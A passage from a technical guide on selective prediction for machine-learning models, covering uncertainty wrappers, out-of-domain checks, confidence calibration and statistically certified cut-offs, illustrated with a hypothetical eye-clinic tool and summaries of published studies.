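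To combine the two estimates, the wrapper needs to know how often the model is right outside the domain. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside it, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, that the model is never right there. The rules of probability then give

chance of error = 1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q)

where s is the chance of being outside the domain and q is the error estimate from the tree. With s = 2% and q = 3%, the total is 4.9%. When s is 100%, so is the total, whatever the quality of the picture.

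Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* gives three cases in which a model reports a 50 km/h speed limit. With GPS coordinates in Mannheim and no rain, the wrapper puts the chance of error below 0.2%. With 7 mm of rain an hour at the same place, the upper bound on the chance of error rises to 1.7%. With coordinates in New York, the bound is 100%. If the car's manufacturer allowed a chance of error of up to 0.5%, the car could act on the first reading, treat the second with caution and refuse the third.

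Experts can easily inspect a tree, but its estimates change abruptly at the boundaries between leaves. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away may fall into one leaf and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres into another with a much higher error rate. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes and compared them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated chance of error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). The plain tree scored 0.122. A random forest, which averages many trees, was slightly better at 0.119, and the other four were worse, at 0.136 to 0.163.

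Gerber and colleagues also found all five alternatives far more overconfident than the tree, but this may be partly an artefact of their measure, which compares estimates with error rates among inputs that share an estimate. A smooth method gives almost every input its own estimate, and the error rate for a single input is always 0 or 1. The published figures for the smoothest methods look consistent with this effect. Even so, the alternatives' small gain in Brier score is a weak reason to give up a tree that an assessor can read.

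### What the traffic-sign and blood-cell studies found

The traffic-sign study, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign. The researchers digitally added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street locations. On test series of ten pictures, the model was wrong 7.9% of the time. Taking a majority vote of its answers for the pictures so far cut the error rate to 5.6% on average and 3.7% by the tenth picture.

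The extended wrapper also gave the tree facts about the series, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote. The tree had at most eight levels and at least 200 cases in each leaf. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper bounded the chance of error below 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The single-picture version's best leaf held about half as many cases, and its upper limit on the chance of error was more than twice as high. The Brier score fell from 0.066 to 0.050 with the vote alone and to 0.036 with the extended tree.

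The most overconfident method the study tested multiplied error estimates from successive pictures, as if two readings that each had a 10% chance of error made one with a 1% chance. It was overconfident because the same fog or dirty lens spoils one picture after another.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to flow cytometry, a laboratory method that identifies blood cells by how they light up under a laser. The study used samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 recorded events (roughly, cells) in each, and four small neural networks that each recognised one cell type. The quality measurements included how crowded a cell's region of the plot was and whether the cells in its cluster had received the same answer.

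The benefit was larger where the networks made more errors. For natural killer cells, the hardest of the three lymphocyte subtypes to recognise, the best wrapper lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B cells and T cells, which the networks already recognised almost perfectly, adding the extra measurements to the basic ones brought no improvement.

Three of the samples that Jöckel and colleagues examined had wide uncertainty ranges or visible mistakes, and each needed a different response. In one, the network was right and the human labels were inaccurate. In another, two cell populations overlapped so much that a person couldn't separate them either, and the laboratory would have needed a new sample or different markers. In the third, the network was wrong and a manual reading would have helped. A builder can use a high chance of error to identify outputs that need attention,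 but not to determine the remedy.

In the third sample, the wrapper's range for the share of natural killer cells was too narrow to include the true value. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the calculation treated cells as independent, although cells from one person resemble each other. The error limits were based on 2.3 million cells, but these came from only 33 people. The traffic-sign data may have the same problem, since the 200 pictures in a leaf could come from as few as 20 series. A builder should count patients, drives or machines as well as individual inputs.

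Neither study tested the domain check. All the data came from inside the domain, so both teams left out the scope model. This is a large gap for the blood samples, because doctors use cell counts to look for immune disorders and all the donors were healthy. Jöckel and colleagues suggest age, sex and the usual range of marker intensities as possible scope factors. The results support the quality tree, although the work comes from the institute that invented it.

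Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* announces a January 2024 German specification on measuring uncertainty in machine learning. The specification includes uncertainty wrappers among its examples, but Kläs was deputy chairman of the project, so their inclusion is not an independent endorsement.

Fraunhofer IESE has separately demonstrated a learned domain check in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*. The check takes 50 inputs at a time and measures the statistical distance between their features and those of the training data. It then converts the distance into an expected error rate, using a curve fitted to traffic signs with artificial blur and fog. Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. For a person detector, familiar photographs scored 0.01 to 0.15, and street scenes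 from another dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47.

These gaps are wide, but house numbers are an easy test for a traffic-sign check. The check also works on batches, which makes it less useful to a wrapper that decides case by case. One child's picture among 49 adults' would hardly change the average, so this kind of check is better at detecting a change that affects every picture, such as a clinic's switch to a new camera.

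### What a domain check cannot see

A domain check uses only the input, so it cannot detect a change in the right answer. Kläs uses the term concept drift for a change over time in the relation between inputs and answers. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A check might detect a new design, but it would miss a new meaning for a familiar sign because the sign would look the same. Similarly, a new clinical guideline might lower the point at which an eye counts as diseased, and the same photographs would then need different answers. Putting an expiry date on the validation at least makes somebody ask whether the right answers have changed.

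The check also misses errors on familiar-looking inputs, such as the clinic's 57 daily errors inside the domain. An attacker can make an input look familiar to fool the model.

A learned domain check can miss unfamiliar inputs. It is fitted to the training data, so it relies on assumptions about how other inputs will differ. If an eye with a disease absent from the training data has the same features as a healthy eye, no cut-off can separate the two. More training pictures of healthy eyes won't help, though different features might. A builder can test the check on examples from outside the domain, but good results on children's eyes are little evidence that it will detect an eye with an unfamiliar disease.

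### Novelty or error as the target

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that much research on such checks has the wrong target. Monitors are meant to discard wrong outputs, but a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. The paper proposes judging monitors by how well they catch the model's errors, which it calls out-of-model-scope detection. In its experiments on popular image datasets, very good results at detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that detected novelty best was not reliably the best at catching errors.

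Suppose the clinic's tool was right on 20 of the 50 outside pictures. A flawless novelty detector would then stop 30 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, and let through the 57 errors inside the domain. It would score perfectly on a novelty benchmark but catch about a third of the errors. In the street-scene demonstration, a large distance from the training photographs likewise doesn't establish that the person detector failed on those streets.

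Predicting a model's errors requires examples with known right answers. A builder can collect these inside the domain, but has few or none for conditions that nobody anticipated. The builder can check for novelty using the inputs alone. An error predictor is also fitted to data, so its estimate for a strange input may be as unfounded as the model's answer. Even when an output happens to be right, there may be no justification for using it. For example, if a clinic has never tested a tool on children, a few answers that happened to be right don't justify relying on it to treat another child.

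Guérin and colleagues have the better argument about evaluation. Where labelled cases exist, a builder should count how many errors the whole wrapper stops, and a domain check that doesn't increase that count needs another justification. But a wrapper still needs a domain check where there are no labelled cases to learn from. The uncertainty wrapper sensibly uses a tree to predict errors where labelled cases exist and a scope model that applies a worst-case assumption elsewhere.

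### Choosing the false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of in-domain inputs that the check stops. A builder can set it without out-of-domain examples by running the check on fresh in-domain inputs and placing the cut-off so that, for example, 2% of them fail. Whether to choose 2% or 5% depends on how harmful it is to stop an in-domain input compared with letting an out-of-domain one through.

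In the clinic, the two rules have caught 35 outside pictures (the numbers caught are invented), and a learned check has to find the remaining 15 among 950 in-domain ones. Suppose the wrapper refuses whatever fails the check and acts on the rest. For an in-domain picture, the average loss is 1.2 if the wrapper acts (a 6% chance of an error with a loss of 20) and 4 if it refuses, so a false alarm adds 2.8. For an outside picture, the loss is 20 if the check misses it and 4 if the wrapper refuses it, so a miss adds 16.

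| False-alarm rate | Good pictures refused | Outside pictures caught | Added cost of false alarms | Added cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned check | 0 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 6 | 27 | 144 | 171 |
| 2% | 19 | 9 | 53 | 96 | 149 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 11 | 133 | 64 | 197 |
| 10% | 95 | 12 | 266 | 48 | 314 |

The best of these rates is 2%, and a check set at 10% is worse than no learned check. Making the check stricter is worthwhile only while it adds fewer than 5.7 false alarms (16 ÷ 2.8) for each extra outside picture caught. Going from 1% to 2% adds about three false alarms per extra catch, and going from 2% to 5% adds about fourteen. Because outside pictures are rare, most of the pictures that even a decent check stops are good. At the 5% setting, about four in five of the patients it turns away had a usable picture.

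The answer changes if pictures that fail the learned check go to the reviewer. A false alarm then adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, which for an average in-domain picture is 1.3 with review and 1.2 if the system acts on it. A check too weak to justify refusing patients may still justify a review, as long as the reviewer has time and spots errors on unfamiliar pictures as well as on ordinary ones. The confidence score also changes these figures, since it may stop some of the same pictures.

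Without examples from outside the domain, the builder can't fill in the "caught" column and can only decide how many needless refusals the clinic will tolerate. That limit must cover all the checks combined, since five independent checks that each refuse 1% of good inputs will together refuse 4.9%. The rate of needless refusals can also be much higher for some groups of patients than the average. If cataracts make older patients' pictures hazy, a rate of 2% overall could be 10% for people over 80, so the builder should calculate the rate for each group before setting the cut-off.

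## Scoring confidence and fixing the cut-off from data

An input that passes the domain check still needs a confidence score to compare with the two thresholds. The eye clinic's thresholds of 0.933 and 0.40 came from costs, and they work as intended only if the score is calibrated. Few models produce a calibrated score on their own, so the builder has to choose a score, correct it, and test the cut-off on labelled cases.

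### What the common scores measure

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the highest class probability, which the model has already computed. It measures how much the top class stands out from all the others combined. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls it the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's failures. Entropy is a related score that uses all the class probabilities and is highest when they are equal.

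The margin is the winning class's raw score minus the runner-up's, and it leaves out every other class. With only two classes, all three scores put the inputs in the same order, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes for a two-class image set. The clinic's tool answers only "diseased" or "healthy", so its builder can use any of the three scores.

An ensemble measures whether an answer depends on random variation in training. The builder trains, say, five copies of the model from different random starting values and runs all five on each input. The copies tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, and often differ elsewhere. The score is their average probability or the share that disagree. This takes five model runs per input, and it can't reveal a mistake that all five copies make.

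A separately trained error predictor is a small second model that learns from the first model's outputs, each labelled right or wrong. It can take all the other scores as inputs, but more inputs do not always help. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and is right on 92.9% of them. It rated each score by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Highest class probability and entropy each reached 0.923, and an error predictor that combined them did no better in practice, at 0.924. The distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class reached only 0.822, and adding it to the error predictor lowered the predictor's result to 0.881.

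The error predictor had only 76 errors to learn from, and the crude distance measure ignored how features vary together. Gogulapati also used only one network, one dataset and no images from outside the domain, so the result doesn't count against using distances in a domain check. It does give a good reason to compare any error predictor with the plain probability before adopting it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) turns this comparison into a general test. If no second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own score does, that score already ranks outputs about as well as possible. If a second model can, the size of its advantage shows how much the ranking could improve.

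### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if right outputs tend to score above wrong ones, and it is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A score can have either property without the other. The clinic's tool is right on 94% of pictures inside the domain, so a score of 0.94 for every picture there would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it could not distinguish between pictures. Halving every score from a perfect ranker would ruin its calibration and leave the ranking intact.

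How much a wrapper can gain depends on how well its confidence score ranks the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot give the upper limit. If a model is right on a share a of inputs, a perfect ranking allows error-free action up to coverage a. Beyond that, the best possible accuracy is a divided by the coverage. With a perfect ranking, the clinic could act on 94% of its in-domain pictures without error, or on 97% with an accuracy of 96.9%. Real scores fall short of this limit, partly because some inputs don't contain enough information to settle the answer.

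A wrapper whose thresholds come from costs needs calibration as well as good ranking, particularly near the thresholds, because it compares the score with a calculated probability. Calibration matters much less when the builder sets the cut-off from labelled cases to meet an error limit, because the cut-off can then be any number on any scale, as long as the ranking is good.

Temperature scaling is the most widely used correction. It divides every raw score by the same number T before converting the scores to probabilities. The builder picks the T that gives the true answers the highest overall probability on labelled cases not used in training. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence.

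Suppose the clinic's builder sorts labelled outputs by margin, takes 200 at each of four values, and finds that T = 2 fits. (The figures are invented, and equal groups make errors look more common than they are.)

| Margin | Probability from the model | Share right among 200 | Probability with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
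| 1 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.622 |

Without the correction, the wrapper would act on the outputs with a margin of 4, since 0.982 is above 0.933. Those outputs are wrong 11.5% of the time, so acting on one has an expected loss of 2.3, compared with 1.6 for reviewing it. With the correction, only the top group passes. A probability of 0.933 means odds of 14 to 1. With two classes, a T of 2 takes the square root of the model's odds, so those odds must reach 196 to 1, a probability of 0.995, before the wrapper should act.

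Logistic recalibration is slightly more flexible. It fits two numbers, a and b, in

probability of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × margin)))

With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case of logistic recalibration where a = 0 and b = 1/T. The extra number, a, matters for the clinic's lower threshold. Temperature scaling always leaves the more probable class at 0.5 or above, so a refusal threshold of 0.40 would never take effect. Logistic recalibration can go below 0.5, but only if the tool is wrong more often than right on its closest calls. Otherwise, every refusal in the clinic will come from the domain check.

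If b is positive, neither correction reorders the clinic's pictures, so neither improves the trade-off between errors and coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on a 100-class image set with three types of network. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved the ranking most, because averaging changes the order of the outputs. They also warn against histogram binning, which replaces each score with the average for its band. All the outputs in a band then tie, so the wrapper can't withhold the worst of them first.

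### Scale sensitivity and the margin

With three or more classes, changing T can reorder the outputs. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, identified this as a weakness of every score built on the probabilities. Suppose a tool that distinguishes three conditions gives picture A raw scores of 5, 3 and −5, and picture B raw scores of 5, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Score | Picture A | Picture B | Ranked first |
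|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, raw scores halved | 0.727 | 0.636 | A |
| Highest probability, raw scores unchanged | 0.881 | 0.859 | A |
| Highest probability, raw scores doubled | 0.982 | 0.987 | B |
| Margin | 2 | 2.5 | B, at any scale |

Picture A's top answer has one serious rival, and picture B's has two weaker ones. Doubling the raw scores reduces the weaker rivals' influence faster. The tool's answers stay the same, but the wrapper changes which picture it withholds first. In 2024, Liang and colleagues proved that as the scale grows, the rankings by highest probability and by entropy both approach the ranking by margin, which is the same at every scale. Yann LeCun and colleagues had already used the margin in 1989 to reject handwritten digits.

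The gain from the margin varied greatly between models. Liang and colleagues tested a network called EVA on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the error rate among accepted outputs over all coverages up to 10%. The average was 0.16% with the margin and 3.2% with the highest probability. When the test set also included distorted photographs and objects from unknown classes, the averages were 0.34% and 5.2%. With other models, on wildlife-camera pictures and Amazon reviews, the two scores performed about the same.

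Later work supports modest claims for the margin. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives conditions under which the highest probability is the best possible score. Under those conditions, the margin is also optimal if the classes below the runner-up have very little combined probability. Picture B doesn't meet that extra condition, because its third class is as probable as its second. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) uses the margin to rank candidate diagnoses for rare diseases. It points out that a shift common to all candidates leaves the margin unchanged by simple algebra, which does not guarantee that the score will work. A builder with three or more classes should therefore rank some labelled cases by each score and keep the score that performs better.

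### What a labelled sample can support

Liang and colleagues compared scores directly on test sets and left the choice of cut-off for later. That choice needs a separate labelled sample, because a cut-off chosen because it did well on some data will usually do worse on new data. Even on fresh data, the observed error rate can be low by luck. If a cut-off accepts 100 labelled outputs and 2 are wrong, the true error rate could easily be 4%.

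The exact binomial upper bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, measures this uncertainty. With E errors among n accepted outputs, the 95% bound is the error rate u at which the chance of seeing E errors or fewer is 5%. For 2 errors in 100 outputs, the bound is 6.2%.

With no errors, the bound follows the formula already given for error-free leaves in the uncertainty wrapper, with 95% confidence instead of 99.9%. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of 59 correct outputs in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, just under 5%. So 59 is the fewest error-free outputs that support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1%, the builder needs 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, and each error increases the number of outputs needed.

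| Errors found | Accepted outputs needed to support 5% | To support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Only outputs that the wrapper accepts count towards these totals. If the clinic's wrapper acts on 60% of pictures, the builder must label about 100 to get 59 accepted ones. A builder who finds an error among the 59 can't label 34 more and use the second row, because the table is valid only if the sample size was fixed beforehand.

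Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, explain why the bound holds even though nobody knows beforehand how many outputs the wrapper will accept. Every labelled case is withheld, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. Each accepted case has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution whatever the number accepted. This requires that the cases be independent and come from the same source as future inputs, and that the builder fix the score and cut-off before seeing the labels. To keep the cases independent, the clinic's 59 pictures should come from 59 different patients.

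### Walking through candidate cut-offs

Builders usually want the lowest cut-off that meets the limit, which means testing several. If five cut-offs each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does can approach 25%.

Testing in a fixed order avoids this problem. Before seeing any labels, the builder lists the candidate cut-offs from strictest to loosest. The builder then tests each in turn at the full 95% confidence, stops at the first failure and uses the last cut-off that passed. Suppose the clinic wants an error rate below 5% and labels 400 fresh in-domain pictures (the results are again invented).

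| Cut-off | Accepted | Errors | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 160 | 1 | 2.9% | pass |
| 0.97 | 230 | 3 | 3.3% | pass |
| 0.95 | 280 | 6 | 4.2% | pass |
| 0.93 | 320 | 11 | 5.6% | fail, stop |
| 0.90 | 375 | 11 | 4.8% | not tested |

The clinic can use 0.95 and act on about 70% of in-domain pictures. It cannot use 0.90, even though that bound is also under 5%, because an earlier cut-off on the list failed, and testing past a failure would again give bad cut-offs many chances to pass. The procedure can approve a bad cut-off only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

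The alternative to testing in a fixed order is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among the candidate cut-offs. With five candidates, each test runs at 99% confidence, and the builder may pick any cut-off that passes. In this example, 0.95 would then fail with a bound of 5.1%, and the clinic would have to use 0.97 and act on 57.5% of pictures. But testing in a fixed order stops at the first failure, even if that is the first test. If the list began at 0.999 and only 40 pictures scored that high, the test would fail even with no errors, because showing an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence takes at least 59 pictures.

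Dividing the 5% among more candidates increases the number of labelled outputs needed. Gogulapati divided it among 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, which raises the number needed to meet a 5% error limit, if none of them is wrong, from 59 to 171. With 1,000 labelled images, a cut-off on entropy could still accept 84.8% of test images under that limit, and one on the error predictor that included distance could accept 80.6%. With 250 images, no cut-off on that predictor or on distance alone could meet the limit. A score that ranks errors among the top outputs needs a larger sample to meet it.

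Dong and Shinnou's theorem also divides the error allowance among a preset list of cut-offs. Their printed algorithm omits this division and takes its candidate cut-offs from the labelled scores, so a builder who copies it loses the theorem's guarantee.

The certified cut-off of 0.95 is stricter than the cost-based threshold of 0.933. If the 5% limit is binding, the clinic has to use the stricter number and review the pictures that score between the two. Reviewing each of these pictures costs only a little more than acting on it, at most 0.25.

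### What the established methods guarantee

The guarantee in the clinic example comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for deep networks. It holds with 95% confidence, and the remaining 5% allows for an unusually lucky sample.

Learn then Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this from error rates to other kinds of risk. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the setting is unsafe, and it returns only the settings for which that hypothesis is rejected. Testing in a fixed order and dividing the 5% are both ways of doing this. The guarantee again holds with a stated probability over the labelled sample.

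Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos and a partly different group, gives a weaker guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes the method as keeping the expected value of a loss below a limit. The loss must be bounded and move in only one direction as the setting changes. This expected value averages over possible labelled samples as well as future inputs, so the cut-off from one particular sample may produce an average loss above the limit, and the method doesn't separately state how likely that is.

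The error rate among accepted outputs does not meet the one-direction condition, because it can rise or fall as the cut-off loosens. In the clinic's table it fell from 3.4% at 0.93 to 2.9% at 0.90. The share of all inputs that the wrapper both accepts and gets wrong does meet it, since loosening the cut-off can only add errors. For that loss, the rule is to choose the loosest cut-off at which

(accepted errors + 1) ÷ (labelled cases + 1) ≤ limit

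With 400 labelled pictures and a limit of 2%, the clinic can allow at most seven errors among the outputs the wrapper accepts, which again gives a cut-off of 0.95. The limit is a share of all pictures, so if the wrapper acted on only 40% of them, the error rate among those, the selective risk, could be as high as 5%. Conformal risk control suits a clinic that cares about the total number of mistakes, but a patient deciding how far to trust an output needs the selective risk.

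The results of all three methods apply to averages over many inputs, not to any particular picture. A wrapper could also stay within its limit overall but exceed it for patients over 80.

### How many labels separate groups need

Certifying each group separately would expose such a problem, but it takes more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many in *Available Guardrails*. They distinguish validity, which means that a certificate can be trusted once the test grants it, from availability, the chance that the test grants one.

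The zero-error figures are a poor guide to availability. Twenty-nine error-free outputs are enough to support an error rate below 10%, but a wrapper with a true error rate of 5% would produce 29 correct outputs in a row only 23% of the time. With 179 accepted outputs, the test allows up to 11 errors. That wrapper would make about nine errors on average and pass roughly four times in five.

Priye and colleagues give these requirements for an 80% chance of certifying each group, with a 10% error limit and at most a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong:

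| Groups certified together | True error rate | Accepted examples needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of accepted examples needed per group depends only mildly on the number of groups, although fifty groups still need 22,500 in total. It depends far more on the gap between the true error rate and the limit, and is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that gap. When the true rate rises from 5% to 9%, the gap shrinks from five points to one and each group needs about thirty times as many examples. If a wrapper only just meets its limit, improving the score or accepting lower coverage will usually help more than collecting more labels.

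Merging groups is another way to save labels. In simulations where the planner was given every group's true error rate and share of traffic, choosing the best merger raised certified coverage by 16 percentage points on average, compared with making the groups similar in size. When the planner had to estimate those rates from data, the gain fell to half a point, because the planner tended to choose mergers that looked good by chance. Drawing up candidate mergers on one part of the data and choosing among them on another recovered 6 points. But against a stronger baseline, which shuffled the groups into random order and then balanced their sizes, the average gain was only 2 points and the median was zero.

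Merging also changes what the certificate covers. A clinic that merges patients over 80 with younger ones can no longer claim a certified error rate for the older group. In one trial, which used requests to a digital assistant, forbidding mergers between different kinds of task lowered certified coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. The permitted chance of a wrong certificate was 10% in these simulations, and Priye and colleagues found that giving a larger share of it to groups close to passing raised coverage without any merging. The gain was about 1 percentage point when they worked from estimated error rates.

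They also tried four other tasks, each with a single trained model. The skin-lesion classifier, which was right on 86% of images, is the closest to clinical use.

| Certified coverage | Error limit 30% | Error limit 20% | Error limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, one certificate | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Skin lesions, seven certificates | 81% | 72% | 46% |
| Language model calling software tools, one certificate | 100% | 79% | 17% |
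| Language model calling software tools, four certificates | 84% | 41% | 9% |

These trials also allowed a 10% chance of a wrong certificate. The lesion classifier's error rate was already below 20%, so a 20% error limit did not reduce coverage until the classes needed separate certificates. With a 10% error limit, the wrapper had to withhold about half of the images to get even one certificate. The language model's results were much worse at the 10% limit, although its overall accuracy of 83% was only slightly lower than the classifier's.

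### What happened to certificates under shift

Every certificate assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled sample. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using five models that sort requests to a digital assistant by purpose. The certificates guaranteed that at least 90% of accepted outputs would be right.

One test raised the share of requests outside the assistant's range from 6.25% to 30%. Under the old cut-offs, only 75.3% of accepted outputs were then right. Reweighting the labelled sample to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but certified coverage was only 45.5%. The reweighting used the true proportions, which a builder would rarely know. With estimated proportions, 86.7% of accepted outputs were right, below the promised 90%, and coverage was 68.7%.

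The other test simulated concept drift by making some confident, correct answers incorrect while leaving the inputs unchanged, so reweighting could not help. When 5% of outcomes changed, recertifying on fresh labels brought the share of correct outputs back to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, none of the repeated trials produced a certificate, and the wrapper withheld every output.

Withholding everything is at least safe, but it depends on somebody noticing the change and collecting new labels. In a test, a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked for a change 40 times had detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 probes. By then the wrapper would have acted on many requests under a certificate that was no longer valid.

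## Combining the domain check with the confidence threshold

The basic sequence runs the domain check first, then applies the confidence thresholds. The alternative adds both signals into one score, so a slight doubt about the domain can change the decision when the output is already doubtful. The single score is better in theory, but it requires a quantity that builders can rarely measure well.

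### Why the domain check usually comes first

The eye clinic's validation study included no children, so it provides no data on how often predictions scored 0.97 are correct for children's eyes, and raising the threshold to 0.99 doesn't fix that. Written rules also take little compute and are easy to audit, and when an input fails one, you can usually tell from the rule how to fix the problem, such as by retaking the picture with the validated camera.

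Confidence can also stay high when the input gets worse. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, a confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, leaving 63.7% of the questions answered. On the same questions with only six frames per video, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9.

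This result is less alarming than it looks, because the threshold did withhold more answers with six frames. Coverage fell to 53.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers was still about 9%. But a rule that counts frames would have detected the problem without running the model and prompted the sender to supply more frames.

### Confident answers about unseen classes

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that decisions based on a confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad when an input belongs to a class the model never learned. Their proof assumes that the model's probabilities for the known classes are exact, so better calibration can't solve the problem.

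The trouble arises because a classifier divides 100% of the probability among the classes it knows, whatever the chance that the input belongs to none of them. If that chance is u, the classifier reports each known class's true probability divided by 1 − u. Two hypothetical pictures show the effect on the clinic's tool.

| | Healthy | Diseased | Unseen disease | Tool's highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
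| Picture C | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Picture D | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 |

The tool answers "healthy" for both pictures, which has a 9% chance of being right for C and a 70% chance for D. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the answer for C and withholds the answer for D. A lower threshold can accept both and a higher one can withhold both, but no threshold accepts the answer for D while withholding the answer for C.

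The paper gives a starker example, in which the known classes are always equally likely. With ten of them, the highest probability is 0.10 whether the chance of an unseen class is zero or 99%, so any threshold either accepts every input or rejects every input. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that the largest raw score can fail too, because it also contains no information about the outside inputs.

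This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often such inputs occur. Narasimhan and colleagues describe the highest probability as a remarkably effective baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The proof is a strong argument for having a domain check, but not for making it a veto. The best rule in the same paper adds the two signals.

### The rule that adds the two signals

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for accepting or rejecting an input when both the in-domain and the outside distributions are known. It uses two quantities:

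- r is the chance that the output is wrong, assuming that the input is in the domain.
- g is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an input is among outside inputs than among in-domain ones. At g = 1.5, it is half as common again.

Take the cost of a wrong act as 1, so that the clinic's refusal costs 4/20 = 0.2, and suppose that 5% of inputs come from outside. Acting on any outside input counts as a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is outside are then g × 0.05/0.95, or g/19. Leaving out a factor that both options share, acting costs r + g/19 and refusing costs 0.2 + 0.2g/19. Acting is therefore the cheaper option when

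r + 0.042g < 0.2

where 0.042 is 0.8/19.

Suppose a picture has r = 0.15 and g = 1.5. It would pass a gate on r alone, which accepts values up to 0.2, and a gate on g alone, which accepts values up to 4.75, the point at which an otherwise certain output is no longer worth using. But its combined score is 0.213, so the clinic should refuse it. The 7.3% chance that the picture is from outside the domain raises the total chance of error from 15% to 21.2%.

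On a chart of r against g, two gates in series accept a rectangle, while the best rule accepts the triangle below the diagonal that joins the two cut-offs. Tightening the gates can fit the rectangle inside the triangle, but the gates then withhold some pictures that the best rule would accept. For example, gates at r = 0.10 and g = 2.3 accept only pictures inside the triangle, but they withhold a picture with r = 0.15 and g = 0.2, whose combined score is only 0.158.

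The extra loss from using the rectangle depends on how many inputs are doubtful on both counts. At its far corner, the chance of error is 36%, so acting has an expected loss of 7.2 in the clinic's units, compared with 4 for refusing. If nearly all pictures have a g close to zero or in the hundreds, few will fall near that corner, and gates in series will do almost as well as the best rule.

Franc and colleagues also cover builders who can't assign a numerical loss to each outcome. The builder sets a minimum share of in-domain inputs to accept and a maximum share of outside inputs to accept, then minimises the error rate among the accepted in-domain inputs. The best rule still adds r to a multiple of g and compares the sum with a cut-off. Choosing the multiple and the cut-off this way requires examples from outside the domain.

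### Extending the rule to three states

The theorem covers only accepting and rejecting, but the same arithmetic works for three states once we assign a cost to degrading on inputs outside the domain. Suppose that cost is 12, as it would be if a review costs 1 and the reviewer misses 55% of the tool's errors on unfamiliar pictures, compared with 25% on familiar ones.

A picture with r = 0.05 and g = 1.5 again has a 7.3% chance of being from outside.

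| | Cost if in the domain | Cost if outside | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 20 | 2.39 |
| Degrade | 1.25 | 12 | 2.04 |
| Refuse | 4.00 | 4 | 4.00 |

Degrading has the lowest expected loss, although the wrapper would act on either signal alone. The confidence of 0.95 is above the clinic's upper threshold of 0.933. For the domain check, acting would still have the lowest expected loss up to g = 2.4 if the tool never erred on in-domain pictures.

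For any picture, comparing the three costs gives two sloping boundaries:

act if r + 0.028g ≤ 0.067

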